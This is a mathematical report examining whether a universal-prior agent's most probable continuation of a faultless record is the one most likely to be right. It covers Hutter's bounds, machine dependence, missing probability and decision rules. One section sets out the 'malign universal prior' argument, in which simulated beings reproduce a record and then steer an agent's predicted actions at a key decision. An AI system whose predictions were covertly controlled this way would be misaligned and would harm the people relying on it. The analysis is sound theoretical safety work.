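The numerator of the utility is the left side of the first line. The denominator is at most the sum in the second, because it covers only the cases in which the marks of the precedent are 1s. Putting the two lines together gives

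$$2^{-(a+b)} \;\leq\; U(w) \;\leq\; 1$$

If each code has 10 bits, every continuation has a utility between about one in a million and 1. The lower limit is the same for careful and reckless driving, and the two inequalities don't determine how utilities are ordered between the limits. For instance, a continuation with a base probability of 0.10 could have a utility of 0.3 while one with a base probability of 0.05 had a utility of 0.6. Calculating program lengths therefore cannot complete the proof by showing that the more probable continuation has the higher utility. If $M$ does rank continuations by how likely they are to be right, it must be because of what the precedent makes probable about the next mark.

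### Why a row of 1s predicts another 1

Every mark in a precedent is a 1. Consider these marks first on their own, as the sequence 111... with $n$ symbols so far. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proved that the probability of a 0 coming next is

$$M(0 \mid 1^n) \approx 2^{-K(n)}$$

up to a constant factor, where $1^n$ stands for a row of $n$ 1s and $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $n$.

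A rough argument shows why. A program that prints $n$ 1s and then a 0 must contain $n$ in some form, because it has to switch at the right place. Describing $n$ takes $K(n)$ bits, so such programs have a total weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$. The program that prints 1s forever does not need to contain $n$, so its weight is the same for every $n$ and keeps $M(1^n)$ above a fixed positive value. Dividing the first weight by the second gives Hutter's result.

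For most $n$, this probability is at most $1/n$, up to the same constant. It cannot be much smaller, because every $n$ has a description of about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2 \log_2 n$ bits. For a typical $n$ near 1,000, the probability lies between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, ignoring the constant. It is higher when $n$ has a short description, so a 0 is more probable after $2^{20}$ 1s than after a nearby number of 1s with no pattern in its digits. An agent's estimate of its chance of being right would therefore dip slightly at such steps, regardless of what it did there. Hutter points out that these spikes in the probability of a 0 cannot be both large and frequent, because the probabilities of a 0 after each number of 1s have a finite sum.

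After a long row of 1s, $M$ gives a much higher probability than Laplace's rule of succession to a long run of further 1s. Laplace assumed that each trial succeeds with the same unknown chance, and that every value of this chance is equally plausible beforehand. After $n$ successes in a row, his rule gives the next trial a $1/(n+2)$ chance of failing, which is close to what $M$ gives for most $n$. But after 1,000 successes, Laplace's rule gives only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next million trials will all succeed. Under $M$, the probability that the 1s go on for ever approaches 1 as the row grows, because the program that prints only 1s has a positive weight from the start. This difference matters for Pyinya's definition of rightness, since a long continuation counts as right only if every mark in it is a 1.

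In a marked sequence, however, the observations and actions between the marks may follow no pattern. Lattimore and colleagues studied this kind of sequence because of a problem in machine learning. A program that learns to read handwriting sees an image, then the correct letter, then another image. A simple rule may give the letter for each image even if no simple rule, or no computable rule at all, determines which image comes next. The usual guarantees for $M$ do not cover such a sequence because they require the whole sequence to come from a computable source.

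Lattimore and colleagues proved that a normalised version of $M$ can nevertheless learn the part of a sequence that follows a rule. This version rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 at each step so that they add up to 1. If a computable rule correctly predicts certain bits in a sequence, and does so infinitely often, the probability that normalised $M$ gives to the correct value of those bits approaches 1. The rest of the sequence need not be predictable. How fast the probability approaches 1 remained an open question.

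Plain $M$ can fail at the same task. The paper constructs a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it. The probability $M$ assigns to the copy still does not converge to 1, because too much of the weight keeps going to programs that end just before the copied bit.

Pyinya's utility avoids this problem, at least for a continuation of one step. It divides the probability that the last mark is 1 by the sum of the probabilities that it is 1 and that it is 0, which is the normalisation that the positive theorem requires. The rule to be learned is that every third bit is a 1.

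Suppose a driver tosses a coin at every traffic light and the judge gives a 1 each time. Neither the lights nor the driving follows a pattern, but the utility of whatever the driver does next approaches 1. This is sensible, because the judge has never faulted the driver for anything.

### A careful driver and a red light

A driver who has always stopped at red and gone at green also has a row of 1s, and as before, one explanation is that every mark is a 1 whatever happens. A program that writes marks this way gives a 1 to running a red light as well as to stopping. Whatever weight such programs have, they mark every possible continuation as right, not just those that follow the precedent.

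Other programs check the behaviour before they write the mark, printing a 1 if the driver has kept to the pattern and a 0 if not. These programs fit the precedent equally well, since the driver has never departed from the pattern, and a longer precedent does not distinguish the two kinds.

Hutter's result makes this precise when the lights and the driving both follow a computable pattern. A program that prints $n$ steps of the pattern and then a departure must contain $n$, which takes $K(n)$ bits whether the mark after the departure is a 1 or a 0. Both cases therefore have a total weight of about $2^{-K(n)}$, each with its own constant factor. Dividing to get the utility of the departure cancels $2^{-K(n)}$ and leaves only the constants.

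So the utility of running a red light stays between two fixed limits, one above 0 and one below 1, however long the driver has been careful. But the utility of keeping to the pattern approaches 1, because the entire marked sequence is then computable and $M$ learns to predict it. Keeping to the pattern therefore has the higher utility after a long enough precedent of this kind.

This rescues part of Theorem 1, but by a different route from Pyinya's. The constants depend on the reference machine, and the precedent may have to be extremely long. If the chance that a departure is wrong were $2^{-20}$, the ordinary chance of an unexpected 0 would have to fall below that before the pattern was favored. By the $1/n$ estimate, ignoring the constant factor, this could take about a million steps for a typical $n$.

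### A repair with two rules

A simpler version of the same idea gives definite numbers. Suppose only two rules for writing the marks have any weight. The lenient rule marks everything as right, and the strict rule marks a continuation as right only if it follows the pattern of the precedent. Both predict a precedent full of 1s, so the precedent leaves their relative weights unchanged.

Let the strict rule take $d$ more bits to state than the lenient one. For every unit of weight on the lenient rule there are then $2^{-d}$ units on the strict one. A continuation that follows the pattern is right under both rules and has a utility of 1. One that departs from it is right only under the lenient rule, so its utility is

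$$U(\text{departure}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{-d}}$$

A departure has a utility of 8/9 (about 0.89) if $d$ is 3, 0.5 if the two rules are equally long, and 1/9 (about 0.11) if the strict rule is 3 bits shorter, so that $d$ is −3. Following the pattern ranks first in all three cases, but by very different margins. An agent with $d = 3$ would give up little by running a red light, whereas an agent with $d = -3$ would almost certainly be doing wrong by running it.

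$d$ may be small even when the pattern is complicated, although the strict rule has to describe the whole pattern and the lenient rule is only a few words long. Any short program for the precedent already contains the pattern, because it uses the pattern to print the driver's actions. The strict rule can refer to that part of the program and add only an instruction to compare.

Knowing where the precedent came from can shift the weights further. Suppose many drivers acted at random, and the record comes from one whom the judge never faulted. If the judge was lenient, such a driver would have stopped at ten red lights in a row with probability 1/1024, whereas if the judge was strict, every unfaulted driver would have done so. Ten stops therefore favour the strict rule by a factor of 1,024, or 10 bits, which lowers a $d$ of 7 to −3. This quantifies Pyinya's reply about the carefree agent, but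 it relies on a fact about how the driver was selected that is not in the sequence.

These utilities also require the weights to stay fixed while the agent compares continuations. Someone else who watched a driver run a red light would have reason to change the weights. Suppose drivers under a lenient judge run half of all red lights and drivers under a strict judge run one in a hundred. Seeing a driver run one should then shift the odds towards the lenient rule by a factor of 50. Starting from $d = -3$, the odds in favour of leniency rise from 1:8 to 50:8, and the utility of running the light rises from 0.11 to 0.86.

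An agent that reasoned this way about its own options could make an action look acceptable just by supposing it had taken that action. But the driver's choice does not change the judge, and a driver who is free to choose either action learns nothing about the judge from imagining one of them. The repair therefore uses the weights that the precedent supports and treats the continuation as chosen rather than observed. Pyinya's formula conditions on the whole continuation as data, so the repair changes the definition as well as the proof.

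The repair depends on the assumption that the strict judge, if there is one, enforces the same pattern that the agent happened to follow. We cannot confirm this from a row of 1s. If the driver always slowed down well before a green light, an accurate description of the driving will include that habit, and approaching a green light at normal speed would then be wrong under the strict rule.

The same assumption treats all departures alike. If the pattern is to stop at red and go at green, then waiting at a green light for a pedestrian to finish crossing is a departure, with the same utility as running a red light. Separating them takes a third rule, under which the only wrong action is to go at red. Suppose the three rules have equal weight. Going at green is right under all three and has a utility of 1, waiting at green is right under two and has a utility of 2/3, and going at red is right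 under one and has a utility of 1/3. This ranking is much more plausible, but it comes entirely from the list of rules and their weights. The utilities would be the same even if careful drivers waited at green so rarely that waiting had a lower base probability than running a red light.

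## What must be assumed about the length of programs?

The most probable continuation of a precedent depends on the precedent, how one counts programs, the choice of reference machine and how many steps ahead one looks. Changing any of the last three can make a different continuation the most probable. Pyinya's theorem, however, refers to the most probable continuation as if the precedent alone determined it.

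### The shortest program or the total weight

Suppose one 10-bit program prints the precedent followed by continuation A, and eight 12-bit programs print the precedent followed by continuation B. No other programs matter in this invented example. A has the shortest program, but the total weights are

$$M(A) = 2^{-10} = \tfrac{4}{4096} \qquad M(B) = 8 \times 2^{-12} = \tfrac{8}{4096}$$

so B is twice as probable as A. Someone who counted only the shortest program for each would have put A ahead by 4 to 1. This can happen when one very simple rule leads to A, while eight slightly longer rules agree on B and differ only about what comes later.

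Some accounts of the theory overlook the difference. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper about a "language of thought" in which Kolmogorov complexity is computable, describes it as a fundamental result of Solomonoff's that the most likely continuation is the one that makes the whole sequence least complex. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, examined what happens to predictions if one follows this rule. He defined

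$$m(x) = 2^{-Km(x)}$$

where $Km(x)$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$, whether or not the program ever halts. So $m$ keeps the largest term of the sum that defines $M$ and drops the rest.

An older theorem that Hutter cites implies that $M(x)$ is at most $Km(x)^2$ times $m(x)$, up to a constant factor. If the shortest program for B has 100 bits, the other programs can therefore multiply B's weight by up to about 10,000, which is equivalent to making its shortest program about 13 bits shorter. A is certain to be more probable only if its shortest program is shorter than B's by more than about 13 bits plus a constant that depends on the machine. If the difference is smaller, one has to count the other programs too.

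Hutter built a machine on which the difference is enormous. One 64-bit program prints 0s forever. Almost every other 64-bit string encodes a number $t$ and makes the machine print 0s until step $t$, then 1s. The one remaining string makes the machine act as an ordinary universal machine, so any ordinary program can also run on it with 64 extra bits.

Now suppose the data is an endless string of 0s. At each of the first $2^{64}-2$ steps, the shortest program that prints a 0 next and the shortest program that prints a 1 next both have 64 bits. The two symbols are therefore tied under $m$ for about 18 billion billion steps, and Hutter counts each of these steps as an error. But at step $t$, about $2^{64}-t$ of the 64-bit programs are still consistent with the data, and only one of them prints a 1 next. The probabilities that $M$ gives to a 1 therefore add up to only about 44 over all these steps.

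When the data involve chance, the rule can fail permanently. The conditional probabilities that $m$ produces are always 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, because each is a ratio of two powers of 2. If a source prints a 1 with probability 3/8 at every step, $m$'s prediction is always off by at least 1/8. Rescaling so that the two probabilities add up to 1 doesn't help, because 3/8 then falls between two neighbouring possible values, 1/3 and 1/2.

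Hutter shows that this can lead to worse decisions. Let the true probability of a 1 be 2/5. An agent can choose a safe action with a fixed loss of 3/8, an action with a loss of 1 if a 1 comes and 0 otherwise, or an action with a loss of 2/3 if a 0 comes and 0 otherwise. The safe action is best, because its loss is 0.375 and the other two each have an expected loss of 0.4. But an agent chooses the safe action only if its probability for a 1 is between 3/8 and 7/16, and rescaled $m$ never gives a value in that range. An agent that uses rescaled $m$ therefore has an expected loss of 0.4 at every step, however much data it has.

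Hutter proves that the predictions of $m$ eventually become correct on any deterministic computable sequence, and he does not suggest that $m$ fails on sequences people meet in practice. Pyinya's theorem uses the full mixture, so these failures do not affect it directly. They would affect an agent that tried to apply the theorem by searching for the simplest explanation of its precedent and following that.

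### A different machine can reverse the order

The full sum still depends on the reference machine. In the earlier example with the history 010101, a program that repeats 01 forever had 10 bits, a program that switches to 0s had 14, and the continuation 01 was more probable than 00 by 13 to 1. Suppose another machine has a built-in instruction for switching to 0s but needs a longer program to repeat a pair. If this swaps the two lengths and changes nothing else, 00 becomes more probable than 01 by 13 to 1.

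The theory does limit how much two machines can differ. If each can simulate the other with a code of $c$ bits, then each prior gives every sequence at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the other gives it. Applying this limit once to each continuation gives

$$\frac{M'(A)}{M'(B)} \;\geq\; 2^{-2c}\,\frac{M(A)}{M(B)}$$

where $M$ and $M'$ are the priors of the two machines. A lead is therefore safe from a change of machine if it is larger than $2^{2c}$ to 1. For a short simulation code of 100 bits, that is $2^{200}$ to 1, so this guarantee is useless for most comparisons between two sensible continuations.

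In fact some universal prior favours any continuation one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the fact that mixing a universal prior with any one hypothesis of the permitted kind gives another universal prior. Take a precedent $h$, choose any continuation $w$, and let $\rho$ be the hypothesis that the sequence is certain to begin with $h$ followed by $w$. Then

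$$M' = 0.01\,M + 0.99\,\rho$$

is also a universal prior, and it gives $w$ a probability of more than 99 per cent after $h$. If $h$ is the record of a careful driver, $w$ could be the future in which the driver runs every red light.

Leike and Hutter used such constructions against AIXI. Their "indifference prior" comes from a machine that uses the first $m$ bits of every program as a key. Where the key has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before the simulated environment receives it. Every key has the same weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive either action, whatever the agent chooses. All policies are then equally good for an agent that cares only about the next $m$ steps. They concede that this machine is unnatural, since it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and that the result disappears if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

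The second construction, the "dogmatic prior", makes AIXI follow any computable policy. It puts most of its weight on environments that give zero reward forever once the agent departs from that policy. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so is not too close to zero. Because it never departs, it never learns that departing would have been harmless. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, which depends on the machine, and that the intelligence measure built on the same kind of prior is "entirely subjective".

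The standard defence of universal priors is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data come in. If a computable source produces the data, the predictions of every universal prior, including the mixture $M'$ above, converge to the true probabilities, and so to one another. If the next steps are not $w$, the hypothesis $\rho$ is ruled out and $M'$ agrees with $M$ from then on.

But an agent has to choose before it sees those steps. It compares continuations of one finite precedent, and convergence doesn't determine which universal prior is right at that point. A longer precedent doesn't solve this problem, because one can construct $\rho$ for a precedent of any length. Leike and Hutter make a related point about the error bound for sequences without chance. The number of errors is at most about the length, in bits, of the sequence's shortest program. If that program has 200 bits and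 the agent faces 50 decisions, the bound allows all 50 predictions to be wrong.

The theorem needs a natural reference machine as an extra assumption, to rule out machines with the driver's future built into them. It is reasonable to think that nobody would choose such a machine, but Leike and Hutter write that researchers have tried to define a natural one and that no answer is in sight.

### How far ahead the agent looks

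The number of steps matters because programs that print the same thing at the next step may print different things at the one after. Suppose that each of the eight 12-bit programs that print B prints something different at the second step, and that the 10-bit program is the only one that prints A. B is twice as probable as A at the first step, but each two-step future that begins with B has a weight of only 1/4096. The one that begins with A still has a weight of 4/4096, which makes it four times as probable as any of the others.

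This is why picking the most probable symbol at each step can miss the most probable pair, and looking one step further can change which first symbol is best again. Suppose a driver turns left with probability 0.6, towards two equally likely towns (0.30 each), or right with probability 0.4, nearly always towards one town (0.36). The most likely first step is a left turn, but the most likely two-step future begins with a right turn. If that future then splits into three, each with probability 0.12, and one of the left-hand futures does not split, the most likely three-step future begins with a left turn.

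Comparing futures of different lengths doesn't remove the need to choose a number of steps, because under $M$ no future is more probable than its own beginning. (With $2^{-K}$ in place of $M$, a longer future can sometimes score higher than its beginning. Hutter points out that a row of 0s is easier to describe when its length is a power of 2, so adding 0s can lower its complexity.) Someone has to pick the number of steps, since neither the precedent nor the prior supplies it.

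The level of detail in the agent's observations has a similar effect. Suppose a driver goes at a green light with probability 0.9, and the camera then records one of 1,000 equally probable images of a busy street. The driver waits with probability 0.1, and the camera then always records the same image of the back of a bus. Each future in which the driver goes has a probability of 0.0009, so the most probable future is to wait. If the camera recorded only "street" or "bus", the most probable future would be to go.

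### What a computer can find out about M

No algorithm can calculate $M$, even with the machine and the number of steps fixed. But a computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight to a total when that program prints the sequence. This total approaches $M$ from below.

A search like this may give the wrong order for a long time. In the example with A and B, suppose the search has found the program for A and three of the eight programs for B. The totals are 4/4096 and 3/4096, so A is ahead. A fourth program for B would produce a tie, and a fifth would put B ahead. As with the search for a shortest program, there is no general way to know whether the search will find more programs for B.

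This leads to a dilemma for defenders of universal priors. They answer the objection about machines by appealing to convergence and the objection about uncomputability by appealing to computable approximations, but these approximations do not always converge.

To see why, take any computable prediction method $P$ and form the sequence in which each bit is the one to which $P$ assigns the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equal. The sequence is computable because $P$ is, so $M$ learns to predict it. $P$ never does, because it gives the correct bit a probability of at most one half at every step. Let $P'$ be a computable method that is like $P$ but reserves a little weight for this sequence. $P'$ soon predicts the sequence almost perfectly, so $P$ and $P'$ disagree about it forever.

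Agents that start with different programming languages are guaranteed to reach the same predictions only if they use the exact universal prior, which no real agent can do. If they approximate it, their predictions may always depend on the choice of language. Pyinya's limited agent, ACItl, uses an approximation, so two such agents using different languages could rank the same two futures differently even with the same precedent, and more experience might not bring them into agreement.

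### The probability that goes missing

The gap in $M$ comes from programs that print the history and then stop. One cannot simply exclude them from the mixture, because no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probabilities, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

In the example with 010101, the gap was 8/80. If stopping counted as an outcome, it would be the second most probable one, ahead of the continuation 00, which has probability 5/80. Anyone who calculates an expected utility has to decide what utility to assign to stopping.

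On a literal reading of the hypothesis, the sequence might end at this point, which for an agent would mean death, since it would have no further observations or actions. The missing 8/80 is then the probability of dying, and the utility function needs a value for a history that stops. The other reading that Wyeth and Hutter discuss treats the gap as ignorance. The program has produced no prediction, so the 8/80 could belong to any continuation, and the agent has a set of possible probability distributions instead of one. They handle this set with the Choquet integral, a generalised average, which here amounts to giving the missing probability to the worst continuation that is still possible. A third option, normalisation, divides the missing probability among the continuations in proportion to the probabilities they already have.

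Suppose the continuation 01, with its probability of 65/80, has a utility of 1, each of the other three pairs (7/80 in all) has 0.5, and death has 0. These invented values give three different answers:

| What happens to the missing 8/80 | Expected utility of the situation |
|---|---|
| Death, with utility 0 | 0.856 |
| Ignorance, with the worst case of 0.5 | 0.906 |
| Normalisation | 0.951 |

The choice can also change which action is best. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a chance of one half that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth $1/2 + 1/4 + \ldots = 1$. If the end is death, always choosing action 2 is worth

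$$\frac{2}{4} + \frac{2}{16} + \frac{2}{64} + \ldots = \frac{2}{3}$$

so the safe action is better.

If the end is only a gap in the agent's knowledge, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every later step, since this environment has no smaller reward. The paper notes that action 2 is then worth more than 2/3 but gives no figure. We can calculate it by splitting each reward of 2 into two parts. The first 1 is guaranteed at every step and is worth 1 in total. The second arrives only while the interaction continues and is worth $1/4 + 1/16 + \ldots = 1/3$. The total is 4/3, so the dangerous action is now better than the safe one.

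The two readings agree if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, because the worst case after the gap is then the same as receiving nothing. They differ if rewards can be negative, since an agent that expects only losses gains by dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also say that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The second reading has the technical advantage that a computer can approximate the value of a policy from below if the utility function is suitable, which is not always possible under the first.

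Pyinya's definition of a policy's value adds up the utilities of complete continuations, so the missing probability contributes nothing. In effect, a history that stops counts as wrong. This matches the worst case, because the lowest possible probability of being right is 0. But this choice is not obviously right, since a driver who reaches home and switches off the engine also stops producing observations and actions without having done anything wrong.

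### Programs that contain agents

A program's weight under the prior depends only on its length, so a program that runs for an immense time may have as much weight as one that finishes at once. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this could make the universal prior "malign". Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in those universes and try to control the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in detail.

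Conway's Game of Life shows how short such a program could be. It is a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few fixed rules, and it can produce very complicated patterns. Xu estimates that the rules take about 4 bytes, a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life about 8, and an instruction to read off one cell at regular intervals about 2. He guesses that a universe with intelligent beings takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes in all. He thinks that describing someone making an important decision with the help of the prior would take at least a million.

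Beings in such a universe could discover that their physics is simple and that the cells easiest to point to strongly influence the prior. They could then simulate other universes, find someone who is using the prior to make an important decision, and set those cells to match everything the person has observed. Their program would predict as well as one that involved no manipulation, so it would keep its weight. At the moment of the decision, they could change the cells to whatever would make the person act as they wished.

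One objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that never switches, as in the example where printing 010101 and then 0s took 14 bits instead of 10. Xu answers that the switch is not written into the program. It contains only the physics, the starting pattern and the instruction for reading cells, and the beings decide for themselves when to deviate. This answers the objection about length, but it gives no reason to think that such beings exist or would bother. Xu accepts that the simulations might take more resources than the influence is worth to them.

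An ACI agent's prediction includes its own next actions. If beings of this kind controlled enough of the weight, the most probable continuation of a faultless precedent would contain the actions they wanted. Checking the precedent would not reveal them, because they would have reproduced every step of it.

Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the work on missing probability, at first rejected the argument. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* he accepts that it has no obvious logical flaw. A program that models the actual universe directly has to describe its laws and also specify where in it the observations come from, which could be anywhere, even inside a star or a cloud of dust. Beings who want influence would simulate only places where someone makes decisions. Their program would then need little extra length to specify the location, and the length saved might make up for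 the length needed to describe their own universe.

Having more simulations does not by itself give them more total weight in $M$. $M$ sums over all programs, so a trillion simulations would supply a trillion programs, but each program needs a pointer to its simulation, and singling out one of a trillion takes about 40 bits on average. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of all the pointers into one universe add up to at most 1, however many simulations it contains. The total weight therefore depends mainly on how short the best pointers are.

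Wyeth lists other conditions that must hold for the prior to be malign. The other universe must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve in it fairly quickly, because a pointer to a very late time may be too long. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes and have plenty of computing power. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators. The universe they want to influence must be computable, or they could not simulate it. Their hypothesis also loses weight each time they might have intervened but didn't. Wyeth expects a predictor to learn eventually that nobody is going to intervene, though this could take many years. He guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

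*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a blog post by nostalgebraist, also objects that the beings would need to understand the prior well enough to control it while having far less computing power than it takes to use it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ greatly in efficiency. For the exact prior, the gap would have to be infinite, since nothing inside a computable universe can calculate $M$.

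The bound on total error does not rule out harmful programs either. In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader argued that it does, but another replied that a program with goals can predict correctly for any length of time and make its one false prediction when it matters.

The closer the honest programs are to a tie, the less weight the simulators would need. If the honest programs give one continuation 13 times the weight of another, simulators who put all their weight on the second must hold about 46 per cent of the total to reverse the order. If the honest programs are split 51 to 49, about 2 per cent is enough.

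## When does the most probable continuation really have the highest utility?

The claim is true in one well-understood case. Suppose someone has to guess how a sequence will continue, and scores 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if it is not. A guess of $w$ scores 1 only if $w$ happens, so

$$EU(\text{guess } w) = 1 \times P(w) + 0 \times (1 - P(w)) = P(w)$$

The most probable continuation is therefore the best guess, whichever prior is used. But Pyinya's claim is about futures that are right, and a future can be right even if nobody would have guessed it.

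### Scoring correct guesses

Statisticians call this scoring rule zero-one loss. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* (2014) lists it alongside rules that lead to different best guesses, such as absolute error, for which the best guess is the median. Suppose a driver will meet no red lights with probability 0.4, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.3. The best guess is zero if only an exact answer counts, but one if the penalty is the distance from the true number.

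Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, shows how well a universal prior does under zero-one loss. He compares someone who always guesses the most probable next symbol under the prior with an ideal guesser who knows the true probabilities. If the ideal guesser expects to make $E$ errors, the user of the prior expects to make at most

$$S + \sqrt{4ES + S^2}$$

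more, where $S$ is the total squared error of the prior's predictions and is at most about $K(\mu) \ln 2$ for a source $\mu$. Suppose the source takes 100 bits to describe, and that even the ideal guesser is wrong three times in ten. Over 10,000 steps the ideal guesser makes 3,000 errors and the user of the prior makes at most about 980 more. Over a million steps the figures are 300,000 and about 9,200, so the excess falls from a third to 3 per cent.

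The guesses may never stop changing. If two symbols are exactly equally likely, a tiny error in the prior's probabilities makes one look more likely, and the error can keep switching between them. Hutter's bound still holds, because choosing wrongly between two nearly equally likely symbols adds almost nothing to the expected loss.

The zero-one result also covers whole texts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, study a method for choosing among the texts that a language model might produce. It gives each candidate $y$ a score $u(y, y')$ for how well it compares with a text $y'$ that a person might have written, then picks the candidate with the highest average score:

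$$\sum_{y'} u(y, y')\,P(y')$$

If $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the only nonzero term in the sum is $P(y)$. Picking the most probable text is therefore a special case of maximizing expected utility.

Requiring an exact match is a harsh standard for a long sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a share-price forecast may still be very useful if it is wrong by a fraction of a cent, but very costly if it is wrong by a few dollars. Giving partial credit can change the best guess. In the earlier example with pairs of symbols, 11 had a probability of 0.4, while 00 and 01 had 0.3 each. If both symbols have to be correct, the best guess is 11. But if each correct symbol earns a point, 01 is the better guess, because it averages $0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3$ points and 11 averages $0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1$.

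*Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) reports that a more thorough search for a language model's probable outputs may find empty texts, repeated phrases or copies of the input. An empty text can be the most probable because each further word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Each long text may therefore be less probable than the empty one, even if long texts together have almost all the probability. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the expected-utility method as picking the most central text in a sample, which is the one most similar on average to the others.

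The zero-one result needs separate alternatives, such as continuations of a fixed length written in a finite alphabet. It doesn't carry over directly to a quantity that varies continuously, like a steering angle, because an exact match then usually has probability zero. Counting a guess as correct if it is close enough, and then shrinking the tolerance, doesn't always solve this. *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (2016) gives a distribution whose single highest point is at 0, although the best guesses never approach 0 as the tolerance shrinks. This can happen because a slightly lower but broader peak holds more probability within the tolerance. *Maximum a Posteriori Joint State Path and Parameter Estimation* (2017) adds that, outside the discrete case, usually no single loss function makes the most probable value the best guess.

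### When some mistakes cost more

Suppose X has a probability of 0.7 and Y has 0.3, but the loss is 5 for failing to guess Y when it happens and only 1 for failing to guess X. For example, X could be a dry road and Y an icy one. Guessing X has an expected loss of $0.3 \times 5 = 1.5$, and guessing Y has an expected loss of $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$. The best guess is therefore Y, although X is more than twice as probable.

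Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives a rule for any such choice between two guesses. Let $a$ be the extra loss from guessing Y when X happens, and $b$ the extra loss from guessing X when Y happens. The best guess is Y whenever

$$P(Y) > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half, and predicting the more probable outcome is the best choice. With losses of 1 and 5, the threshold is 1/6.

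Only the differences between losses matter. In one of Hutter's examples, carrying an umbrella gives a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, while wearing sunglasses gives a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella has a loss even in rain because sunshine would have been better. Choosing wrongly adds 0.1 to the loss in sunshine and 0.7 in rain, so the umbrella is the better choice once the probability of rain is above 1/8.

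Universal priors also do well with unequal losses. Hutter proves a bound of the same form for any losses within a fixed range, even if they change from step to step or depend on the history. Suppose again that the source takes 100 bits to describe, and that X and Y occur with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at every step. Over 10,000 steps, someone who knows these probabilities and always guesses Y has an expected loss of 7,000. Someone who uses the universal prior to minimize expected loss has an expected loss of at most about 10,500. Someone who always guesses X, the more probable outcome, has an expected loss of 15,000, even if they know the probabilities.

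These theorems justify using the prior for probabilities, but someone still has to supply the losses, and better predictions don't correct a mistake in them. Ichihara and colleagues prove a similar result for texts. Their bound on the shortfall in utility shrinks with more samples and more training data, but an error in the utility function adds a term that doesn't shrink. Hutter's theorems also assume that a guess does not affect what happens next, as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. An agent's own actions are part of the sequence that Pyinya wants to predict, so choosing them is a different problem.

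### Likely to happen and likely to be right

Pyinya's utility is also an average of 1s and 0s, but the 1 goes to a future that is right, not to a guess that comes true. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes agents with a similar reward, where 1 means good and 0 means bad. The best agent has the highest expected total reward, and it gets no reward for doing something merely because it was probable.

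Pyinya's argument involves three probabilities, all given the precedent. $P(w)$ is the probability that $w$ happens. The utility, $P(J=1 \mid w)$, is the probability that $w$ is right if it happens. $P(w \mid J=1)$ is the probability that the future is $w$ if we also know that it is right. Pyinya moves from the first to the second without showing that they rank futures in the same order. The analysis and examples that follow are original to this report.

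There are two ways to write the probability that $w$ happens and is right, and they must be equal:

$$P(w)\,P(J=1 \mid w) = P(J=1)\,P(w \mid J=1)$$

Dividing by $P(w)$ gives Bayes' theorem:

$$P(J=1 \mid w) = P(J=1)\,\frac{P(w \mid J=1)}{P(w)}$$

A future can therefore be common among right futures just because it is common in general. Suppose three possible futures have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their chances of being right are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1.

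| Future | Base probability | Utility | Probability that it happens and is right | Probability if the future is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Suppose 1,000 drivers are in the same situation. The first future happens to 600 of them, of whom 300 are faultless. The second happens to 200, of whom 180 are faultless, and the third happens to 200, of whom 20 are faultless. The best guess about what one of the 500 faultless drivers did is the first future. But a driver who can choose any of the three should choose the second, provided that choosing a future does not change the chance of being faultless in it.

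A predictor that learns only from the 500 faultless records cannot detect this difference, because those records don't show that the first future went wrong for another 300 drivers. It learns only the probabilities in the last column. An agent that always picked the future the predictor rated most probable would be right half the time. If it instead chose at random according to the predictor's probabilities, it would be right with probability $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.36 \times 0.9 + 0.04 \times 0.1$, or about 63 per cent. The first version of ACI chose its actions in this way.

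### When the rankings agree

In statistical terms, $P(w)$ is a prior probability and the utility is a likelihood. The future most likely to be right is the maximum likelihood estimate, and the most probable future among right ones is the maximum a posteriori estimate. *Noise Benefits in Expectation-Maximization Algorithms* notes that the two are the same if the prior is uniform.

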